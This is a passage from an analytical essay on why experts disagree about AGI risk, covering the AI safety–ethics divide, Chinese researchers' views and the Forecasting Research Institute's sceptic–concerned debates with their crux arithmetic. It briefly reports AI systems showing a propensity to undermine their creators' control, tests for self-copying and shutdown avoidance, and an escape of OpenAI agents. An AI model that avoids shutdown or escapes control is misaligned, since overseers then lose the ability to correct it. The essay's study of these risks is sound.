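The category may also be too broad. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that it can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, but objects that Torres often blurs the difference between what people believe and the premises behind a debate. Someone can fear an AI takeover because it would kill their children, without caring about space colonies or trillions of future lives. Longtermist philosophy also can't explain many of the 5% estimates that AI Impacts got from researchers who had hardly thought about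 the subject.

The history still matters. If builders and doomers got their belief in superintelligence from the same books, their agreement is weaker evidence for it. And if AGI is partly a choice about what to value, it is reasonable to ask who made that choice and what kind of future they wanted.

### Sharing problems without sharing a worldview

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) proposes that the two fields work together on problems they already share, without first settling their philosophical differences. It contrasts this with attacking the other side, ignoring it, or coexisting politely while pursuing separate agendas. Polite coexistence can easily happen, even at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at its 2026 conference, note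 that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems by comparing 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from labs and research institutes. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and recorded the risks and remedies they discussed. Researchers in both fields worried about models that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, poor records of training data, weak governance and malicious use. They also used some of the same tools to look inside neural networks, ethics researchers to find bias and safety researchers to find dangerous behaviour.

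AI safety and AI ethics researchers used different methods. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system would affect, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning, a method missing from the ethics papers.

Sorting papers by where they came from avoids the problem with keywords, but it counts a paper on controlling AI as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference. Such a paper then looks like evidence that the fields overlap, so this study may exaggerate what they share, just as Roytburg and Miller's may exaggerate how far apart they are. The abstracts have also become more alike over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have come to resemble ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this could partly reflect AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose sound similar.

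A joint project could be modest. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) and to treat different groups fairly. Such a test could reveal problems that either field might miss alone. For example, a stricter filter might block more dangerous requests but also refuse harmless ones more often when they are written in certain dialects.

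Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave worldviews out partly because comparing them would take sociological research they had not done, and partly because some differences may be impossible to reconcile. They also admit that confrontation is sometimes better than compromise, because compromise can help companies look responsible without changing much. They don't yet have a way to decide what to do when the fields recommend opposite actions, which can happen even when both sides agree on the facts. For example, an ethics researcher might want a company to release a model's weights so that outsiders can examine it for bias, while a safety researcher might want the weights kept secret so that criminals can't remove the safeguards.

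## Chinese AI researchers and the Silicon Valley debate

The communities described so far argue mostly in English, and many of their members work in or around San Francisco. China is the other major centre for training advanced models, and its labs use much the same methods. Chinese researchers should therefore have roughly the same hopes and fears about AGI as Americans if the technology determines experts' views, and different ones if local norms matter more.

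### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and some who knew the Chinese research community described wide doubt there about an intelligence explosion. The paper quotes only one of them, a professor from China. People on the social network Weibo had told the professor that an explosion was impossible or years away. The professor also called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and thought they simply wanted to make money from AI.

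This is weak evidence, since people who comment on Weibo aren't necessarily researchers. The professor is also a counterexample, having predicted in the same interview that companies would try to remove humans from AI research. The interviewers heard similar remarks about scepticism in Germany and Britain, but these are too few and too vague to support a comparison with a European hub.

First-hand reports from China in 2026 provide somewhat better evidence. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2, toured most of the leading labs that spring. He wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that researchers there saw their job as building the best model, and that far fewer of them than in America had formed opinions about long-term social risks. Graylin's impression from a Shanghai conference in July was that labs treated safety as a matter of obeying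 the rules, and that losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

### The scientists who signed warnings

Several of China's most senior scientists take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), as did Hinton. Zhang also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists from China and the West draft joint warnings. The other founders were Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China.

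At the first dialogue, in October 2023, participants warned that uncontrolled AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing the following March, the signatories wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed red lines for AI systems, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Yao signed both statements and a third in Venice that September. In Shanghai in 2025, he, Zhang, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement saying that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

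The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, had a different emphasis. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a statement mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, with loss of control as a further challenge. The signatories may have worried more about immediate misuse by then, or they may have chosen a subject that governments could agree on. Graylin thinks Chinese regulators might be receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists, but probably not to ones about loss of control.

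These signatures show that eminent Chinese scientists share the fear, but not how many of their colleagues do. Counting each document as a separate sign of Chinese concern would also exaggerate how widespread that concern is, because the same few names keep appearing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded in 2025. Zeng also co-led an international report on AI safety and co-wrote one of the few relevant Chinese surveys.

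*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reason to doubt that such warnings are meant for foreign audiences, because most of the comments it collects come from Chinese-language platforms and speeches to Chinese audiences. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He later argued that work on defences should speed up while AI development continues. He also hopes that AGI will help humanity overcome the limits of the body.

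How these scientists use their resources is another test of how serious they are. Huang's academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to advance as fast as capability, and his lab does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, has warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, so his warnings also suit its commercial interests.

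### Surveys of Chinese opinion

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the most relevant survey, which collected 1,032 responses in China in 2021, before ChatGPT. Of these, 29% came from people who researched or developed AI. The survey used "strong AI" to cover both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 68% of respondents thought strong AI posed an existential risk, and 77% thought people should develop it. Among the 63 respondents who held honours from Chinese AI organisations, the figures were 72% and 79%, so at least 30 of them held both views.

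Chinese respondents therefore combined hope and fear, much as AI scientists elsewhere do. But the 68% doesn't show that they were more worried than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, because someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have answered yes. The survey was also open to anyone with the link, which the team shared among friends on WeChat.

Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. But they compare two different measures: the date by which foreign experts gave human-level AI a 90% chance, and the share of Chinese respondents (89%) who chose any date at all, including an open-ended "after 2120". In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, researchers who had studied in Asia expected very advanced AI sooner.

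Zeng's centre ran another poll after the 2023 pause letter. The Jamestown Foundation reports that only 27.4% of respondents supported a pause in training more powerful systems. But 91% wanted every large model used in social services to follow a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework, according to *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023). Even among researchers who worked on large models, 81% supported the framework, compared with 93% of other AI professionals. The difference could reflect incentives, since the first group would have to follow the rules.

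### Founders and state advisers

Company founders are the most open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", and the newsletter High Capacity quotes the heads of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Moonshot expressing similar ambitions. They may not speak for the whole industry, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions among companies that mostly compete on efficiency and adoption.

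Chinese founders also tend to picture AGI differently from American founders. Graylin found that Chinese labs define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes a common theory that AI has to learn from the physical world. A model would direct a robot, observe the results and use them to improve itself. This would be much slower than software rewriting software, because building robots and moving objects takes time. People who hold this theory have a technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, regardless of their colleagues' views.

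State advisers disagree about AGI risk. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It made loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same month, the report that Zeng co-led for China's main internet conference warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures for halting models. The legal scholar Zhou Hui wanted the central government to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. Others, such as the government adviser Gong Ke, think spreading useful AI matters more to China than pursuing AGI.

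CAICT's ranking is close to the priorities of AI researchers in general, few of whom named existential risk as their main worry in the UCL survey. The ranking would look complacent in Berkeley, but the survey suggests that Silicon Valley may be the unusual place. Comparing China with it can therefore make Chinese experts seem more distinctive than they are.

Policy is also changing. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages researchers to "explore pathways" to AGI, although Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. In May a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen on the government's agenda but that leaders had not decided what they thought about it. The guest attributed the rise mainly to the technology's progress, but also to Chinese groups that had promoted the issue. By September China's AI regulator had flagged loss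 of control as a risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an English translator who chooses only one can change what an expert seems to be worried about. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders it as "safety/security" in his version of the CAICT report (Ding, in *ChinAI #343*).

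Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information, which includes keeping AI from producing politically sensitive content. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to focus on dangerous abilities and malicious use, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. A lab could truthfully report heavy spending on *anquan* without having tested whether its model would resist being shut down. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The 91% who supported mandatory "safety" rules may also have had quite different rules in mind.

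The usual Chinese term for "AGI" is also ambiguous. It translates literally as "general artificial intelligence", and Qian thinks readers of a 2017 government document could reasonably have taken it to mean AI with many uses. The 2026 plan is clearer because it lists AGI separately from general-purpose models.

Translation can't explain everything, however, because even researchers who spoke good English seemed puzzled by Lambert's questions about long-term risk.

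### Why the labs sound different

Business pressure probably explains part of the contrast. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, according to Graylin, and its founder is among the most outspoken about AGI. But Z.ai and Moonshot also talk about AGI, even though they have to sell products. American labs need customers too, and people there still discuss extinction at work.

China's shortage of chips may have more influence on how researchers think. If automated coding leads to AGI, the country with the most computing power will probably build it first. If robots and factories matter more, China has the advantage. Qian suggests that this gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour the theory that AGI depends on robots and factories, and Americans a similar reason to favour software. Both groups may still sincerely believe the theories that suit them.

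Some Chinese labs do much the same work as Silicon Valley labs but describe it differently. In February 2026 the company MiniMax reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but it did not use the term "recursive self-improvement", as people in San Francisco would. Alibaba's Lin Junyang was more direct, predicting in January that "AI training AI" would become a reality, according to Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). If labs that use similar methods describe them so differently, the technology alone can't determine the framing.

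The state may also decide whose job it is to think about the future. *Mandate of AI*, an essay by a member of Lambert's tour group who grew up in China, argues that Silicon Valley expects founders to define the future, while in China the state defines it. On this view, questions about lost jobs and inequality belong to officials and the academics they fund. This would explain why lab researchers had little to say about employment, even though China's official AI safety framework discussed falling demand for labour in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2025). Academics also influence the state. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo.

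Limits on speech are harder to assess. Lambert first attributed the researchers' silence to humility, then corrected his article to say that they had grown up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. *Mandate of AI* reports that founders who had publicly announced plans for AGI became modest in front of Western visitors, and calls this "the wisdom of what not to say". In America, by contrast, lab staff seem to sound more alarmed in private than in public. Another member of the group cautioned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying to make a good impression.

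Yao, Zeng and Zhang Bo openly discuss dangers such as extinction, so the subject is evidently not forbidden. But a famous professor may be able to say things that a young engineer can't. An anonymous commenter who claimed to work at one of the labs replied to Lambert's article that building superintelligence takes moral and political maturity, and that power and a pure engineering mindset often drown out such thinking. This is only one comment, but it shows how visitors could miss a concern that exists.

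Lack of contact with American ideas is a weaker explanation. Many younger Chinese researchers follow the debate on X, and nearly every developer Lambert met was keen on Claude. When DeepSeek released a new model in 2026, people online were reading the 245-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model they couldn't use. But far fewer Chinese researchers belong to a community like Berkeley's, where friends, funders and housemates all ask about AI risk. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and found that 11 groups wrote a substantial portion of them.

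Chinese researchers have also seen different evidence. *Mandate of AI* cites an estimate that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. If people at American labs were frightened by what their newest models did in tests, Chinese researchers could be calmer simply because they hadn't seen such models. In that case, their concern should grow as their own models catch up. The regulator's warning in September 2026 fits this prediction, but it also came shortly before talks with the United States, when China had a diplomatic reason to discuss the subject.

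### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has yet asked matched groups of Chinese and American experts the same questions. A fair study would compare lab engineers with lab engineers and professors with professors. It would define AGI by what it could do, and ask separately about accidents, attacks, censorship and loss of control so that respondents didn't have to interpret *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. If, for example, 47% of researchers in one country and 35% in the other saw at least a 10% risk of extinction, the study would need about 260 people from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

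The researchers would have to keep the answers anonymous and convince participants of this. They should also report how many people answered "don't know". In *ChinAI #144*, Ding points out that in one worldwide risk survey, very many people in China gave that answer and strikingly few in the United States did, which can distort a comparison of the remaining opinions.

People who move between the two countries could help separate the explanations. If Chinese researchers who later took jobs in San Francisco were already more worried than their classmates, selection would explain at least part of the difference. If they became more worried only after moving, the cause could be either their new colleagues or their access to stronger models. Comparing those who joined frontier labs with those who joined nearby universities would help distinguish these two causes, because both groups would hear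 the local arguments but only the lab researchers would work with unreleased models.

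## Two attempts to change experts' minds

Experiments can also help explain why experts disagree, and unlike a change of job or country, they can alter one thing at a time. If experts disagree about AGI because they haven't heard the other side's arguments, hearing them should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with eight weeks of discussion in 2023, and a 2025 survey did so with a few minutes of reading, but neither changed many minds.

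### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

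Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

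Many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can find talk of extinction exaggerated and still want researchers to take the risk seriously.

### Knowing the vocabulary

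Field also asked how well respondents knew terms from AI safety and machine learning, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency of different goals to require the same subgoals. For example, an AI trying to cure cancer and an AI trying to make money would both benefit from gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, even if neither had power as an end goal. Of the respondents, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

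Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). They were also less likely to think that people can always switch AI off (−0.30). Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

These correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other could account for, which is about 5% and 9% here. Knowing the term also had almost no correlation (0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. If knowledge caused concern, that correlation would probably be higher.

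A stronger correlation would still not show whether the worry or the vocabulary came first, since people who already worry about AI often join the safety community and pick up its vocabulary there. Teaching someone the vocabulary may therefore do little to make them worry.

The handful of safety researchers could have produced most of the result by themselves. On average, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.6, while everyone else rated it about 3.3. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.5 points higher than the others did on its five-point scale, their answers would create a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other respondents.

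Such correlations can be misleading. Respondents who knew more about one of the machine-learning terms, Markov random fields (a statistical tool), were more likely to think AGI too far away to worry about (0.28). Field's correlations don't show that safety knowledge causes concern, any more than this one shows that technical knowledge causes complacency. Both may simply reflect what different communities teach their members.

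### A few minutes of reading

The survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. *Myths and Moonshine*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley, summarised the worries about AI alignment. Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential older warning, dealt mainly with other technologies. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, vividly described the near future. The fourth text, a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a comparison.

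Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing, though it didn't clearly change their views either.

The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Two groups of that size would need average answers about one point apart, the distance from "neutral" to "disagree", to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but could still miss a modest effect.

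Experiments on the public can be much larger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Their result is evidence against the argument that talk of existential risk distracts ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms, though funders and lawmakers might respond differently.

Some comments from Field's respondents suggest why a text may fail to persuade people who understand it. One objected to predicting human-level AI by extending a trend in computing power, and compared this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." These readers rejected the kind of evidence they were given, so more of it would probably not have persuaded them.

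### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute began with a tournament in 2022. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

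Some readers blamed the format. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction. He doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was long enough to absorb them.

The institute's next project covered only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

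The project ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to choose them. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who gave 5%, would have fitted neither group, so the project can't show whether people in the middle are easier to persuade.

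Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The two groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's positions.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading on AI risk, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. This made the project a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

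### Who moved, and why

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the direction of their change depends on which average one uses.

Much of the change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures had just signed the public statement on extinction risk, which made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take over without quickly wiping people out.

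Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a dangerous period in which AIs would have growing control over people but not yet complete superiority. At least three raised an estimate at some point partly because other people were more worried than they were. Some safety experts criticised this kind of deference in their own field, though here it had little effect on the totals.

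Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the rest didn't change their minds. When the project ended, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that human survival would require many things to go right.

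### The arithmetic of a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising. A good crux needs both a large effect on the estimate and a reasonable chance of going either way, since an event that almost certainly won't happen is unlikely to settle anything.

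The arithmetic limits how far people can expect to move. Someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, but think it would be 15% if a certain event occurred, and give that event a 20% chance. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If *x* is the estimate should the event not occur, then

5% = (0.2 × 15%) + (0.8 × *x*)

The first term comes to 3%, which leaves 2% for the second, so *x* is 2.5%. This person must therefore halve their estimate if the event doesn't occur. If they would raise it to 15% after bad news but keep it at 5% otherwise, their average later estimate would be 7%, so they should say 7% now.

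Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for the estimate they would give if the event happened, and used this rule to calculate the estimate they would give if it didn't. For example, a concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30% and thought there was a 20% chance that leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if this happened, so it should rise to about 34% if it didn't.

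The same rule led one sceptic to reconsider an initial estimate of one in 100 million. The sceptic said on a call that there was about a 50% chance of changing that figure within seven years, almost certainly upwards. An estimate with a 50% chance of rising can at most double when it rises, because the other possible estimate can't be lower than zero. Anyone who expects a bigger rise has started too low. The sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

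A low starting estimate therefore limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. Most of these sceptics could expect to stay close to their starting estimates, however open-minded they were.

### Which questions could narrow the gap

The table shows the median answers to five of the questions. For comparison, the median estimate of the risk at the start was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants.

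| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (sceptics) | Chance of the event (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
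| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together, but its effect was small. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues used as typical, the sceptic "Blake" put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned "Yael" at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would grow from about 23 percentage points to 30. If it did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Allowing for how likely each result is, the gap should shrink by about one point on average. Using a logarithmic measure, Rosenberg and colleagues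 put the reduction at about 5% of the disagreement.

So this crux would help mainly by reassuring people like Yael if nothing happened. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is relevant but doesn't settle the question by itself, because a positive answer requires METR or a similar group to conclude that models can do all three things outside a test.

The question about alignment researchers would probably widen the disagreement. It was among the most informative for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it wouldn't have changed their estimates. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". The researchers would most likely not halve their estimates, so people like Riley would become more worried and the sceptics would keep their estimates.

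Several popular topics were useless as cruxes, so people can argue about them for years without getting any closer to agreement on extinction risk. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate because of faster economic growth, mandatory government testing of AI or a partisan split over AI in America.

Even when a dramatic economic change did matter, participants disagreed about what it would mean. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median concerned participant gave 43%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely and eight would think it less likely. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

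These figures depend on people predicting their own reactions, which they seem to do poorly. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how governments and the public responded. The concerned group also considered what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate of the later risk was 37%, which would make the deaths a sign of greater danger. After about an hour, it was 17%, which would make them a sign that people would respond in time.

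### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

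The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay of centuries. The last few per cent of tasks might still need people, just as self-driving cars have needed them in the hardest driving situations. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI without them would struggle to control physical resources. The sceptics also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

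Participants then considered a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being. The table shows the median probability that at least one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

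The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the full thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group saw a 40% chance, so they seem to disagree more about when things will go wrong than about whether they will.

But they may have had different disasters in mind. For the period before 2100, most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from futures in which people survive but live badly, for example under constant surveillance. Extinction accounted for less than a tenth of a percentage point. Extinction was the largest part of the concerned group's estimate. The survey didn't break down the later periods in the same way, so the apparent agreement could partly come from counting the sceptics' dystopias and the concerned group's extinctions as the same outcome. There is also no track record of anyone forecasting centuries ahead.

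The agreement affects what "sceptic" means. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. An investor who quoted this group's 0.12% as a reason to ignore AI risk would be misrepresenting at least some of its members.

### Why so little changed

Projects of this kind normally end without agreement. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars about 13 adversarial collaborations and found that the projects rarely produced a clear winner but usually led to a better understanding of the problem. The sample included only people who had finished a project, so the typical attempt may go worse.

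Differences in worldview are probably the most important explanation for the lack of movement on AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. The concerned group started from the fact that other large animals have often died out when humans arrived, and thought human survival would depend on many things going right in sequence.

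These starting points can produce the whole gap between the two groups' estimates. If extinction requires five steps, each with a 25% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival requires five steps, each with a 95% chance, the risk of catastrophe is about 23%. Both calculations are correct, and neither group's individual numbers look extreme. The groups disagree about which list of steps describes the world, and facts about current AI models don't settle that. When the sceptics summarised the other side, they left out the argument that survival requires several steps.

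**Different standards of proof** explain some of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such theories because nothing like AGI has happened before. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, since the historical record favours their opponents. That may explain why the concerned group relied on theory, but it doesn't make its theories more reliable.

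If METR found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, still a small fraction of the concerned group's. Such a finding would leave most of the gap between the groups, which suggests that lack of proof is not the main obstacle to agreement.

**Group loyalty** is harder to assess. For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants might follow their own side, or they might see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but the answers fit both.

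Both sides also had reasons to keep their views. Another commenter argued that safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters could raise their estimates to 2% or 3% without losing much, but their reputation may rest partly on staying calm when other people tell dramatic stories.

Experts with **justified confidence** would also barely change their estimates. The sceptics had already debated AI risk in the tournament, and safety researchers usually know the standard objections to their views. A careful person shouldn't change an estimate much after hearing familiar arguments. But at least one group must be badly wrong about the risk, so familiarity with the arguments can't fully justify both groups' confidence.

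Knowing that capable, well-informed people disagree is also a reason for some doubt, but it doesn't determine which estimate to adopt. If each group had given the other's final estimate the same weight as its own, averaging the probabilities would have put both at about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives more influence to very small probabilities, would have put both at about 1.7%. Neither group's median came close to either figure.

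The sceptics' forecasting record is weak evidence that their forecasts for 2100 deserve more weight, because it comes mostly from questions about geopolitics that closed within two years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that forecasts of existential risk get feedback slowly and have few good early indicators. In the tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in 2025. The concerned group knew more about AI, but that knowledge is also a limited guide to how societies respond to danger.

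Further experiments could separate some of these explanations. Organisers could hide which side had written each argument, and if the same argument then persuaded more people, loyalty would be part of the problem. They could also have the same 22 people debate an unrelated long-range question. If the concerned participants trusted long theoretical arguments there too, they would be applying a general standard of proof. Otherwise, they might be making an exception for a conclusion they already held.

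## Estimating AGI outcomes without assuming doom or utopia

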